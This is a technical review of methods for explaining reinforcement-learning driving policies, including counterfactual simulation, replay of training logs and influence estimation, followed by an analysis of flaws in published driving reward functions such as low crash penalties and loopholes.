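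Splitting the bars over time would not help either. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du et al., 2024) trains a network to predict each of the next several rewards instead of their total. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo et al., 2025) does this for each component, and for rejected actions as well as chosen ones. These predictions show whether a policy expects its reward soon or much later. But in the example, at every step, slowing down earns 6.4 and speeding up earns an average of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so the two plots would be identical.

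The method of Ruggeri and colleagues can also predict events such as crashes. A plot of crash probability would show 0% for slowing down and 20% at the first step for speeding up. An engineer could add this prediction to an existing policy without changing its reward or how it drives.

A larger penalty would make a crash bar more useful. In Lunar Lander, a crash deducts 100 points and has its own reward component. Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised to find that this component had little influence even on policies that landed safely. Close to the ground, decisions depended mostly on extra rewards for slowing down and approaching the landing pad. The policies avoided crashing largely because of these rewards, which would be important to know before changing them.

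Bars cannot show anything the reward leaves out. *DriveZero* (2026), for example, describes a driving system that splits its reward into eight components for training and diagnosis. The components add up exactly to the full reward, but that reward does not account for red-light violations, so the researchers have to report them separately.

### Simulating the rejected action

COViz, a tool from Amitai, Septon and Amir's *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), explains a choice by showing where the alternative would have led. At each step of a simulated drive, COViz saves the situation, makes the car take its second-best action and lets the policy drive on for seven steps. It then returns to the saved situation and continues with the action the policy chose. One video shows both versions, with a red rectangle representing the alternative car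 as it moves away from the real one. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (2023), describes the method more briefly as "contrastive highlights".

Two experiments tested COViz on three highway policies with the same rewards as the first three in the earlier study. In the first experiment, 115 people each saw one type of display. Those who saw COViz with bars answered 64% of the questions about priorities correctly, compared with 45% for bars alone, 42% for COViz alone and 31% for ordinary clips. In the second, 49 people used all three explanations, and the results were similar: 63% for the combination, 48% for bars and 40% for COViz. The combination always came last, so practice may have helped, but this cannot explain the first result.

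People again preferred a display that worked less well. In the second experiment, 57% ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last. One participant called the combination "too confusing".

COViz can show a crash that the bars would not show, if it happens within seven steps of the chosen or second-best action. But the second-best action is often safe too. In the crosswalk problem, the best action for a car at three cells and speed 1 is to hold its speed, the second-best is to brake, and accelerating (−88) causes a collision. COViz would compare holding with braking, so it would not show the collision. An engineer can choose a different alternative, such as the worst action, but the experiments did not test this.

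Changing one action may also make little difference, because the policy can correct it at the next step. When Amitai and colleagues selected moments by their gaps in Q-value, as HIGHLIGHTS does, the car returned to its original path so quickly that the two versions looked almost the same. So they instead selected moments by the difference in value between the two states reached after seven steps.

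### Measuring a habit across many drives

A car may follow others too closely in hundreds of slightly different situations, and its choice may look reasonable in each one. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose describing such a habit with a single number. For tailgating, they collect states in which the car is close behind another and average the probability that the policy does *not* slow down. If the policy slows down with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three such states, its tailgating score is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.4.

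Calculating the score requires no new simulations, so an engineer can track it throughout training and compare policies on the same states. However, its definition counts every action except slowing down as tailgating, so a car that always changes lanes to overtake would get the worst possible score of 1.

Rachum and colleagues demonstrate the idea in a new version of a widely used highway simulator. The reward subtracts 1 point for a collision and adds up to 0.4 per step for speed and up to 0.1 for staying near the right-most lane. They plot how much each component adds to the return during training, which amounts to a reward trace of training instead of a single drive.

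During the first 4 million steps, the car learns to slow down and keep to the right, and its survival rate rises from 0.04 to 0.85. It then learns to drive faster and collides more often, because the extra reward for speed exceeds the extra penalties for collisions. The separate reward components show this trade-off directly, whereas the total reward alone did not explain why some policies at Xie and Liu's intersection also earned more reward while crashing more often.

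The researchers also define a collision score. They picked six states by hand in which moving left, moving right or speeding up led to a crash two steps later, and averaged the policy's probability of taking the dangerous action. A low score would show only that the policy avoids those six mistakes, and it could still crash in other situations. Similarly, they point out that an overtaking score based on changing lanes 20 metres behind another car may be misleadingly low for a policy that waits until it is 10 metres away.

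So far, BXRL measures habits but does not explain them. Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could find the causes, for example by identifying the training experiences that raised a score, but they have not implemented any of them.

### Predicted rewards along two paths

*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) compares the futures that follow a traffic-light controller's chosen action and a rejected one. The controller selects one of four light patterns every five seconds at a simulated crossroads, and its reward depends on the change in total waiting time. A human operator decides whether to follow the controller's recommendation.

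At each decision, their tool, SPOT, draws 100 actions from the policy's probabilities, groups identical ones and simulates each different action once. It repeats this from every resulting state until it reaches three decisions, or 15 seconds, ahead. It then compares the path that begins with the action drawn most often to the path that begins with the action drawn second most often. Both paths continue with the most frequent action at each later step. For each path, SPOT records the rewards, the network's value estimates and the queues, so the operator gets something close to two reward traces of the near future. It also summarizes the comparison with one of three labels, TRUST, WATCH or INTERVENE.

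In the main test, a stopped vehicle blocked a lane for ten minutes. The queue behind it was too far back for the sensors to detect, so the controller's input still showed light traffic. Ten seconds after the blockage began, SPOT advised the operator to intervene and suggested a different light pattern. About four minutes later, with the lane still blocked, it advised the operator to trust the controller.

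Gozlan and Goldman conclude that looking ahead can reveal the effects of a problem that the sensors miss, but their evidence is weak. They do not show what SPOT would have recommended at the same moment without the blockage, and ten seconds is little time for a queue to build up. SPOT also simulated the future with the blocking vehicle already in place. At a real crossroads, the simulator would include that vehicle only if someone reported it or another sensor detected it. The network's value estimates don't help here, because they rely on the same sensors as the controller. The researchers have not yet tested whether SPOT helps operators make better decisions.

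A driving version of SPOT would also miss some of the most dangerous outcomes. SPOT draws actions according to the policy's preferences, so it would almost never simulate accelerating towards the crosswalk when that action has a Q-value of −88. It also simulates each action only once, so brakes that fail one time in ten would usually work in its prediction. An engineer would have to repeat each simulation many times to include such failures, as with a crash-probability map.

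## CARLA: a driving choice traced to logged mistakes

COViz and SPOT explain a decision by simulating what happens after it. An engineer can also search the training history for the events that made the policy prefer one action over another. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) does this for a car in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. The car's policy is a table of Q-values, so the researchers could repeat its training with chosen events removed and calculate exactly how each choice changed. In one case, the car's preference for braking and steering left over driving straight on depended on a single earlier run in which it left the road.

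### The task and its rewards

The car drives a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, who crosses in 80% of the training runs. Every 0.2 seconds it picks one of nine actions, each combining steering (left, straight or right) with a pedal command (throttle, coast or brake). Its state has seven features, each divided into levels. Four are the car's speed, its steering position, and its sideways offset and direction relative to the route. The other three are the type of any nearby object, the gap to it and whether it is in the car's path.

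The car earns 1 point per metre of progress and 50 for reaching the goal. It loses 0.1 per decision and 0.4 for standing still unnecessarily. Leaving the road costs 100 points and ends the run, and a collision also ends it. Four minor hazards cost 1 point, the same as a metre of progress:

- A corner of the car leaves the road.
- A corner of the car enters the oncoming lane.
- An object is less than 2 metres ahead or 1 metre to the side.
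- The car drives at 1.5 metres per second or more within 4 metres of a pedestrian who is on its path or entering it.

The discount factor is 0.98. A car driving steadily at 5 metres per second gains 0.9 points per decision, which gives a discounted total of 0.9 / 0.02 = 45 over an endless drive. Ordinary driving therefore has Q-values of around 40.

Training has six stages, from a straight road to the full loop, and each stage starts with the table from the one before. The car moves to the next stage when it reaches the goal from at least 16 of 20 slightly different starts. It learns from trial and error and from a rule-based teacher's demonstrations. In the last two stages, the teacher can also take over near pedestrians.

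### Replaying the log

During training, the software logs the state, action, reward and next state for every update to the table, whether the run ended, and a label for any collision, road departure or minor hazard. Irfan and colleagues call the labelled updates *bad experiences*. The software also logs the step size, which is the fraction of the way the update moved the Q-value towards its target. For the *n*th update of a given state and action, the step size is n^(−0.6), so it falls from 1 for the first update to 0.66 for the second and 0.06 for the hundredth.

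To replay a stage, the software starts from the table as it stood at the beginning and applies the logged updates in order. This reproduces the trained table exactly, and the researchers call the result FULL. They then make two altered tables:

- **SKIP** leaves out all the bad experiences.
- **NEUTRALIZE** keeps them but removes the penalty from each reward. A run that ended in a road departure still ends there.

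Both replays recalculate every target from the altered table, so a change in one state spreads to the states that lead to it.

Suppose the car drives straight on from the same state three times. The first and third times, all goes well and the target is 40. The second time, it gains a metre and then leaves the road, for a reward of 1 − 100 = −99 (ignoring the small cost per decision). The Q-value of driving straight on develops as follows:

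| Update | Step size | FULL | NEUTRALIZE | SKIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Road departure | 0.66 | −51.7 | 14.3 | left out |
| Normal driving | 0.52 | −4.3 | 27.6 | 40 |

If braking is worth 30 in this state, FULL and NEUTRALIZE brake, while SKIP drives straight on.

Skipping an event can also make an action look better than it is. Irfan and colleagues show this in CliffWalking, one of six small problems they first tried the method on. All Q-values start at zero, and normal training lowers the value of stepping off the cliff to −109.17. Without those updates, the value stays at zero and the SKIP policy keeps walking off the cliff until time runs out. The NEUTRALIZE policy avoids the cliff because its training still includes falling and returning to the start.

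### Results by training stage

The researchers tested all three tables from 40 new starts, which shifted the car by up to half a metre sideways and turned it by up to about 6 degrees. The table shows how many of these drives reached the goal:

| Stage | Bad experiences, share of updates | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 19% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 25% | 38 | 40 | 40 |
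| Loop | 20% | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 32% | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 14% | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 22% | 33 | 0 | 0 |

The bad experiences made almost no difference on the straight road, at the turn or around the parked vehicle, but on the full task the car could not complete the loop without them.

SKIP's failure there is hard to interpret. It lost 22% of its updates, and Irfan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test removing the same number of ordinary updates. They also altered only the last 1,200 runs of the full-task stage and do not report how well the car drove before those runs. If the car already failed from every start, SKIP's zero would mean that the remaining updates did not teach it the task, rather than that it lost a skill.

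NEUTRALIZE gives better evidence because it keeps every update. All 40 of its failures on the full task were road departures, which had carried a penalty of 100. It also did much worse than SKIP on the loop and with the pedestrian. SKIP leaves no record in the table of what happened when the car cut a corner, whereas NEUTRALIZE records the progress the car made but not the penalty, so cutting corners can look attractive.

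### The road departure in episode 435

In one state, the trained car chooses "left + brake" over "straight + throttle". The log search traced this choice to training run 435, in which the car chose "straight + throttle" in the same state and left the road. The resulting update lowered the Q-value of "straight + throttle" from 41.65 to 32.53.

This drop also shows roughly how much experience the car already had. The target was about −99, or 141 points below the old value, so the step size must have been about 9.12 / 141 = 0.065. The formula gives that step size at roughly the 95th update. A plain average of 95 outcomes would have given this one a weight of about 1% and lowered the value by only 1.5 points. Q-learning gives recent updates more weight because early targets are based on poor estimates, but this also lets one recent accident determine a choice.

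The researchers replayed the log with only this event changed and compared the two actions at the end of training:

| Replay | Lead of "left + brake" | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log | 6.14 | left + brake |
| Without the event's penalty | 0.48 | left + brake |
| Without the event | −1.49 | straight + throttle |

The event shifted the margin by 7.63 points. The penalty accounts for 5.66, and the other 1.97 come from the step's own reward and from the end of the run, when the car lost all the progress it could still have made. That loss was just enough to keep "left + brake" ahead even without any penalty. Reward decomposition could show how much penalties contribute to a choice overall, but not which past event they came from.

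### Forty-seven decisions

To find more decisions to explain, Irfan and colleagues looked at the test drives in which the trained car reached the goal but SKIP or NEUTRALIZE failed from the same start. The loop, pedestrian and full-task stages had 143 such cases. In 140 of them, at least one of the failing car's last ten decisions differed from what the trained table would have chosen. The researchers took the last such decision in each case and merged repeated states, which left 47.

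For each decision, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences they could remove (for a SKIP failure) or neutralise (for a NEUTRALIZE failure) to change the trained table's choice. The search covered only events in that state and in the states that either action led to. They found a group for each of the 47 decisions, and in 46 the trained table switched to the failing car's action.

The switch is expected. SKIP differs from the trained table only in lacking the bad experiences, so removing all of them must reproduce SKIP's choice. It is more informative that removing just one was enough for 25 of the 47 decisions.

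In 29 of the 46 successful cases, the group consisted of earlier occasions when the same action in the same state had ended badly, as in run 435. In another 15, the bad experiences came from the state that the action led to, so the car had learned to avoid the action because of what tended to happen next.

The researchers also ran two controls. The first removed the same number of bad experiences from elsewhere in the log, and it never changed the decision. This is a weak test, because an update in a distant state can affect the decision only through a chain of other updates. The second removed ordinary experiences of the failing car's action in the same state. This was possible for 26 decisions and changed six of them, so some choices depend on uneventful driving as well as on mistakes.

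Small groups may also be enough because many choices were close. On the full task, the median gap between the two best actions was 0.009, on a scale where ordinary driving is worth about 40. In five of the 47 decisions, the car chose an action that training had never updated. The log can explain why the car avoided the alternative in those states, but it contains no evidence that the chosen action was good.

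### Handing over control

A change in one decision matters for safety only if it changes how the drive ends. The researchers therefore let SKIP or NEUTRALIZE drive up to the explained decision and then handed control to the trained table. They did this in ten drives and excluded one that had left its original path before the handover.

The trained table reached the goal in three of the nine remaining drives. When the explaining events were removed from its log, it failed in all nine, in the same way and after the same number of steps as the original car. Removing the events is the right test, but nine drives are too few for a firm conclusion. Even if the events made no difference, three changed outcomes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

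In the other six drives, the handover came one to four steps (less than a second) before the car left the road, and the trained table could not recover. The explained decision was therefore often not the mistake that caused the failure. An engineer would have to look further back, to when the car could still have stayed on the road.

When the trained car drove by itself, it also passed through the explained state in only 38 of the 140 cases, so most of the explanations concern what it would do in states that another policy reached.

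### From a heatmap cell to its causes

A state-action heatmap of this policy would show the same "left + brake" cell whether the choice came from one accident or from hundreds of drives. Replay can attach the events responsible for the choice to that cell, so an engineer can look at run 435 and judge whether driving straight on caused the departure.

This check is useful because the seven features can give the same state to different physical situations. For example, a car entering a bend and one halfway round it might have the same feature levels. If the car left the road in one situation, it may now brake unnecessarily in the other. The logged drive could reveal this error, which the heatmap would not show.

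A reward trace of run 435 would show a drop of about 100 at the end, but not whether that drop affected any later choice. Many other experiences could have done so, since the last 1,200 runs of the full-task stage alone contain 75,614 bad ones. Replay connects a reward in one training run to a decision in a later drive. It also shows that the policy can depend on a heavily penalised experience, so an engineer who deleted the experiences with the worst rewards from the log could make the car less safe.

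### What the fixed log leaves out

Replay changes the table but not the data the car collected. If the car had not left the road in run 435, it would have kept rating "straight + throttle" highly in that state. It would probably have tried that action again, might have left the road a few runs later, and could then have ended up with the same policy. The replay shows that this table depends on that event, but not that the car would drive differently today if the event had never happened.

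The results also come from one table and one set of fixed routes. Irfan and colleagues trained each stage only once, so another training run might produce different policies and explanations.

The trained car failed from 7 of the 40 starts on the full task, and with so few starts its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 33%. Tracing a choice to its source does not show that the choice was good. The search used only starts from which the trained car succeeded, so it skipped these seven failures. An engineer could apply the search to them by naming a better action and looking for the events that made the car reject it. For a safety review, that would be more useful than explaining why the car avoided the mistakes of a deliberately damaged copy.

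### Estimating the same effect in neural networks

Updating a neural network's estimate for one state also shifts its estimates for others, so the obvious way to measure an event's influence is to retrain without it. Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, estimated that this would take about 462 days for a simulated humanoid robot, even if they removed experiences 5,000 at a time.

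Their alternative took about one day. They built the policy from 20 small networks and used each group of experiences to train about half of them, chosen at random. To estimate a group's influence, they switched to the networks that had not trained on it. However, any two groups share many networks, so removing one group also removes part of the influence of others. The method also changes how the policy learns, so it can't explain a policy already trained in the usual way.

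Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, work with ordinary networks. They score each record by comparing the direction in which it pushed the weights with the direction that would make a given action more likely. They used these scores to study how a car in a highway simulator learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were ones in which slowing down had turned out well, whatever the traffic. Later in training, they came from similar situations, with a vehicle close ahead. The scores cover only one round of training at a time. According to Hu and colleagues, they also have no clear interpretation as a measure of what would happen without a record.

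Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, follow a record's influence across several rounds. They separate its effect on later weight updates from its effect on which data the policy collects next, which D'BEAST holds fixed. Including the second effect hardly improved their estimates for two simulated robots. This is only weak evidence that D'BEAST loses little by ignoring that effect, because the test covered just two rounds of training, while the full-task log covers 1,200 runs. The estimates also had a rank correlation of only about 0.2 with the results of actual retraining, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

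Part of the error comes from how the network is trained. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu et al., 2026) tested such estimates on image classifiers and language models, but not on reinforcement learning. For one image classifier, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining fell from 0.79 to 0.09 when the training steps were 100 times larger. Estimates were also less accurate for examples from early in training, because the errors had more time to build up.

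Two other studies trace the behaviour of networks that learn by copying demonstrations. In *IF-CPS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) look for the demonstrations behind a controller's safety violations. They planted faulty demonstrations in six small control problems, and their method detected these better than a standard estimate did in 18 of 24 settings. They used only three training runs per setting, and the results for a simulated quadrotor varied widely between runs.

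Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) come closest to real driving software in *PAD*, which uses planners that work from camera images. They ranked 208,413 synthetic demonstrations by estimated value, divided them into five groups and retrained one planner five times, leaving out a different group each time. Removing either of the two lowest-ranked groups improved the planner's driving score, and removing any of the other three lowered it. This supports the ranking for groups of about 42,000 demonstrations, but gives little evidence about any single one. The rankings for three planners also hardly matched, so engineers would have to repeat the analysis for each policy.

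Even accurate attributions may not help people understand a policy. In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier study that explained decisions by retraining without whole clusters of runs. They could not support its claim that people can identify the runs behind a decision. Irfan and colleagues did not test their explanations on people.

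They suggest using their exact results to check approximate methods. Researchers could apply an estimator to the same driving log and see whether it finds run 435. An estimator that missed the event in a table would be a poor choice for explaining a more complex car's choices, though finding it would not prove that the estimator works for a large network.

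## Published driving rewards: what the numbers measure

The road departure in run 435 changed the car's later choices partly because a designer had set the penalty at 100 points, where another designer might have chosen 10 or 10,000. A rising reward trace indicates better driving only if the reward measures good driving, and many published rewards did not measure it.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. They studied ten of these closely and wrote to the authors for details missing from the papers. The journal version (2023) treats failure on the first five of its eight checks as a flaw and failure on the last three as a warning. In the 2021 version, failure on the fifth was also only a warning.

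### The eight checks

| Check | Problem | How many had it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19, and 2 more arguably |
| Preference order | A drive that people consider worse gets a higher total | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Driving beats staying parked even at an unacceptable crash risk | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | A policy can earn reward through behaviour nobody wants | One mild case |
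| Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that matters | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Two parts of the reward count the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the trained policy looked good | 8 of the 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the time step or the conditions that end a run | 9 of 10 |

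In the classic loophole, a car drives in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. To test for a loophole, an engineer takes a drive with the unwanted behaviour, edits it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compares the total reward for each version. If the unwanted version scores higher, the reward has a loophole. Knox and colleagues found no drastic cases, and they suspect this is because designers had already noticed such cases and adjusted their rewards.

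A designer who tunes a reward while watching one algorithm train for a few hours may produce a reward that suits only that algorithm and that amount of training. A later comparison with other algorithms would then be unfair.

The researchers checked rewards for missing attributes using a list of eight: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger experience and effects on the world outside. They acknowledge that judging whether a reward covers each one is subjective. Attributes can also be redundant. For example, a reward with separate penalties for collisions and repair costs counts the same damage twice.

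### Paying for a way of driving

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards for behaviour that the designer expects to lead to good results. Designers are tempted to use it because a reward for reaching the destination may arrive minutes after the decisions that led to it, whereas a reward for staying in the middle of the lane arrives immediately. Other publications describe rewards for overtaking or keeping a distance from other cars, or penalties for changing lanes, turning the steering wheel or having the turn signal on.

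Each of these hints is sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In a racing game, a reward for staying in the centre of the track kept cars off the fastest line, as its designers noticed. Shaping can also speed up learning, which makes the training curve look better, while lowering the best result the policy can reach.

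Some forms of shaping are safe, in the sense that they leave the best policy unchanged. The best-known method gives every state a score, called its potential, and pays only for changes in it:

shaping reward = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ(s) is the potential of the present state and Φ(s′) is that of the next. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the destination in metres and γ = 1. The car then earns 1 for each metre it gets closer and loses 1 for each metre it gets farther away, so driving in a circle earns nothing overall. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, but none of the eight separated it from the true reward or argued that it was safe.

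It is not always clear whether a reward is a hint or measures an outcome. Some US states require drivers to keep right unless they are overtaking, so a reward for driving in the right-most lane, like the one on the simulated highway, could count as a reward for obeying the law.

### A crash or a parked car

The second check compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. People would agree on which is better. Knox and colleagues estimated the undiscounted total reward for each drive in nine of the ten papers (in the tenth, a crash appeared impossible). The crash had the higher total in seven of the nine.

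The original reward for the CARLA simulator, for example, gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. A crash subtracts 0.00002 points for total damage and up to 2 more if the car ends up outside its lane. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway scores about 500 + 3 − 2 = 501, while a parked car scores 0.

Another reward grants up to 1 point per step for driving at the right speed, with ten steps per second, and deducts 1 point for a crash. The penalty therefore cancels at most a tenth of a second of driving at the ideal speed. As on the simulated highway, the main deterrent to crashing is the reward lost on the rest of the route.

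### The crash risk at which driving breaks even

The remaining two rewards give a parked car a higher score than one that is certain to crash. The third check is to find how likely a crash must be before staying parked scores higher than driving.

Let S be the total for a successful drive, C the total for a crash and P the total for staying parked. If the car crashes with probability q, attempting the drive is worth (1 − q)S + qC on average. Setting this equal to P and solving for q gives the break-even risk:

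q = (S − P) / (S − C)

In the crosswalk example, the totals are 3 for success, 0 for staying put and −100 for a crash, so the break-even risk is 3/103, or about 2.9% per drive. A policy that hits the pedestrian once in 40 drives therefore scores higher on average than one that never moves. To lower the break-even risk to one in a million, the crash penalty would have to be about 3 million points.

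The published rewards give these results:

| Task | Successful drive | Crash halfway | Parked | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through crowds | −31.42 | −2,342 | −120 | 3.8% |
| Intersection with a clear view | 0.8 | −10.1 | −1 | 16.5% |
| Roundabout | 1,225 | 601.5 | −50 | None |
| CARLA's original reward | 1,003 | 501 | 0 | None |

"None" means that even a guaranteed crash halfway scores higher than staying parked. The journal article's crash total of −515.71 for the crowd-driving task must be an error. The stated penalty, 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5), gives −2,342 at the assumed speed of 1.35 metres per second, and only that value produces the article's result of 3.8%.

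Knox and colleagues convert these risks into distance per crash to compare them with human driving. At the break-even point, there are (1 − q)/q successful drives for every crash, and the crashed drive adds half a route. The crowd-driving route is 40 metres long, so the reward breaks even at one crash per (25.1 + 0.5) × 40 metres, or 1.02 kilometres. The intersection reward breaks even at one crash per 0.11 kilometres.

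They compare these figures with the crash rate of US drivers aged 16 and 17, multiplied by 37 to estimate the rate when drunk. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than that. Even the strictest, the one for crowds, rewards driving more than parking for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk teenagers.

This comparison is rough because the human figures include only crashes reported to the police, and driving 40 metres through a crowd is harder than driving 40 metres of average road. But together these differences would have to account for a factor of 2,000 to explain the gap.

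A more serious objection is that a policy crashes constantly at the start of training, so a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that one common algorithm learned policies that barely moved when the reward was −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The Racetrack networks also stayed still when the crash penalty was too large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value during training. An engineer can also train with one reward and evaluate the policy with another. A low crash penalty may be useful for training, but reward totals calculated with it should not be used as evidence of safety.

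### What the flaws look like on a reward trace

In a trace of CARLA's original reward, a crash can have little visible effect. The running total climbs to 503, drops to 501 on impact and ends there. On a plot scaled to fit the whole drive, that drop is less than half a percent of the height. The parked car's trace stays at zero, so a reader who assumes that higher is better would rank the drive that crashed above the parked car.

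Calculating the risk tolerance requires three traces, one each for a successful drive, a crash and a parked car. Their final heights are S, C and P in the break-even formula, so an engineer can calculate q before training anything.

Reward shaping can make a trace fall when the car does the right thing. If the reward favours staying centred in the lane, the trace dips as the car swerves around a child and recovers once the car returns to the centre. A loophole tends to produce a suspiciously regular trace. For example, a circling car earns the same reward on every lap, and its cumulative reward keeps rising long after it should have arrived. With redundant attributes, the trace of the summed reward shows one large drop, and only separate traces for each component show that two penalties were applied to the same event.

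If a reward omits an attribute of driving, its values don't show the omission. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies by letting many simulated cars learn in traffic with each other. Their reward penalised a car for crossing a stop line while the light was red. The line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so one policy learned to run the red light by driving around the line in the oncoming lane, which kept the red-light component of the reward at zero.

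The researchers found this by watching recordings of 110 red-light violations that the CARLA benchmark had counted. About 16% were of this kind. Most of the others came from a difference in definitions, because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the intersection when the light turns red.

Readers also can't tell from a reward trace whether the reward was designed by trial and error. If it was, the designer kept changing the reward until the policy trained on it looked good, so we should expect a healthy trace. An incomplete description limits what readers can learn from the plot. For example, without the time step, they can't tell whether 100 steps are ten seconds of driving or a minute and a half.

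### Comparing totals and separating them

Across the nine rewards, totals for successful drives range from −31.42 for crowd driving to 1,065,960 for the racing game. These totals don't measure which car drives better. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes its total ten times as high. Halving the length of a step doubles the total of a reward given at every step.

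Each reward weighs speed, comfort and crashes differently, so rescaling all totals to run from 0 to 100 would not make them comparable. Comparing two policies trained on different rewards requires a common measure that neither designer tuned, such as collisions per kilometre.

Even totals from the same reward can rank policies wrongly. For example, two policies might each succeed in 90% of drives under the roundabout reward. In the remaining 10%, one does not set off and the other crashes halfway. The first averages 0.9 × 1,225 + 0.1 × (−50) = 1,097.5. The second averages 0.9 × 1,225 + 0.1 × 601.5 = 1,162.65, so the policy that crashes ranks higher.

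Plotting each component separately, on its own scale, makes the small crash penalty visible. It also shows when one component gets worse while the total improves. *HAD* (2026) compares training a planner with a combined driving score as the reward and training it with the score's parts kept separate. Separating them raised the overall result from 87.8 to 88.6 and the collision score from 97.9 to 98.2, but the progress score fell from 88.1 to 87.4.

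Like the highway bar charts, component traces leave out anything the reward omits, so an engineer also needs traces of other outcomes, such as running red lights or stop signs and the distance to the nearest pedestrian. The code that records these outcomes should be separate from the reward code. If the program that logged red-light violations had used the same short stop line as the reward, it would have missed the same cars.

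### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers now design their rewards around the known flaws and describe them in full, but shaping, single totals and tuning by hand remain common. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) repeats the advice to reward outcomes, but finds shaping still useful and calls reward design an open problem. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, describes poorly shaped rewards as a widespread limitation. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (March 2026) still rewards speed and penalises distance from the lane centre.

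*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes adjusting rewards by trial and error. With a high reward for speed, the cars only accelerated and soon crashed, so the researchers lowered it. Later the cars kept switching between empty lanes, so the researchers added a constant reward for being in the right-most lane.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) make the clearest break with reward shaping in *CaRL*, which uses a simpler reward. They had found a loophole in a popular CARLA reward that rewards a car for matching a target speed. The target is zero at a red light, so a stationary car receives the full speed reward. Some policies learned to wait through the green light for the next red one. Their reward traces would have risen steadily while the car stood still.

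Their own reward is the percentage of the route the car completes in each step, multiplied by factors between 0 and 1 for lesser faults such as speeding. Any major fault ends the run, and a collision or red-light violation also subtracts 1 point. The whole route is worth 100 points, so a car cannot raise its total by waiting or circling. The reward still includes one hint, a factor that shrinks as the car moves away from the lane centre. Without it, the cars ignored lanes.

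This reward still fails the second check. A parked car earns 0, and one that drives perfectly and crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49. The problem also arises if a car at the halfway point can either stop for good or continue, with probability q of crashing immediately and probability 1 − q of earning the remaining 50 points. The expected additional reward for continuing is 50(1 − q) − q, which is positive whenever q is below 50/51, or about 98%.

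Yet the policy trained on it drove more safely than earlier ones. On a CARLA benchmark, its vehicle collision rate was 0.36, compared with 2.42 for a policy trained on the older reward, although the newer policy also had far more training data. Failing the check therefore doesn't make a policy dangerous in every situation. When the car can finish safely, doing so earns the most reward. The flaw matters when the car has to choose between a risky move and standing still, as it might behind a stopped lorry on a narrow road.

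*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case in which a car drives into an obstacle because the accumulated penalties for waiting exceed the penalty for a collision. Its reward has no penalty for running out of time, and it penalises getting dangerously close to others as well as hitting them. The researchers scale each component from 0 to 1 before weighting it by priority, so the weights show which components matter most. At simulated intersections, this reward reduced collisions by 21% on average compared with other rewards. The researchers still tuned the weight of the crash penalty by hand, and they kept rewards for staying near the centre line and close to a desired speed.

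The self-play reward of Sisask and colleagues narrowly passes the second check at the settings they used for testing. A car earns 0.25 for each of up to eight waypoints and loses 2 for a crash at 10 metres per second. Without the small per-step terms, success is worth 2, a crash halfway is worth 1 − 2 = −1, and staying parked is worth 0. The break-even risk is therefore 2/3, or 67%. By this measure, the reward is far more tolerant of crashes than the 2019 crowd-driving reward.

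**Rewards from language models.** In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), a model that works with images and text writes the reward as computer code, and a separate measure of success scores the policy trained on that reward. This automates trial and error, so the result depends on what the measure of success includes. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) objects that such rewards still add all the objectives into one number, and proposes ranking them instead.

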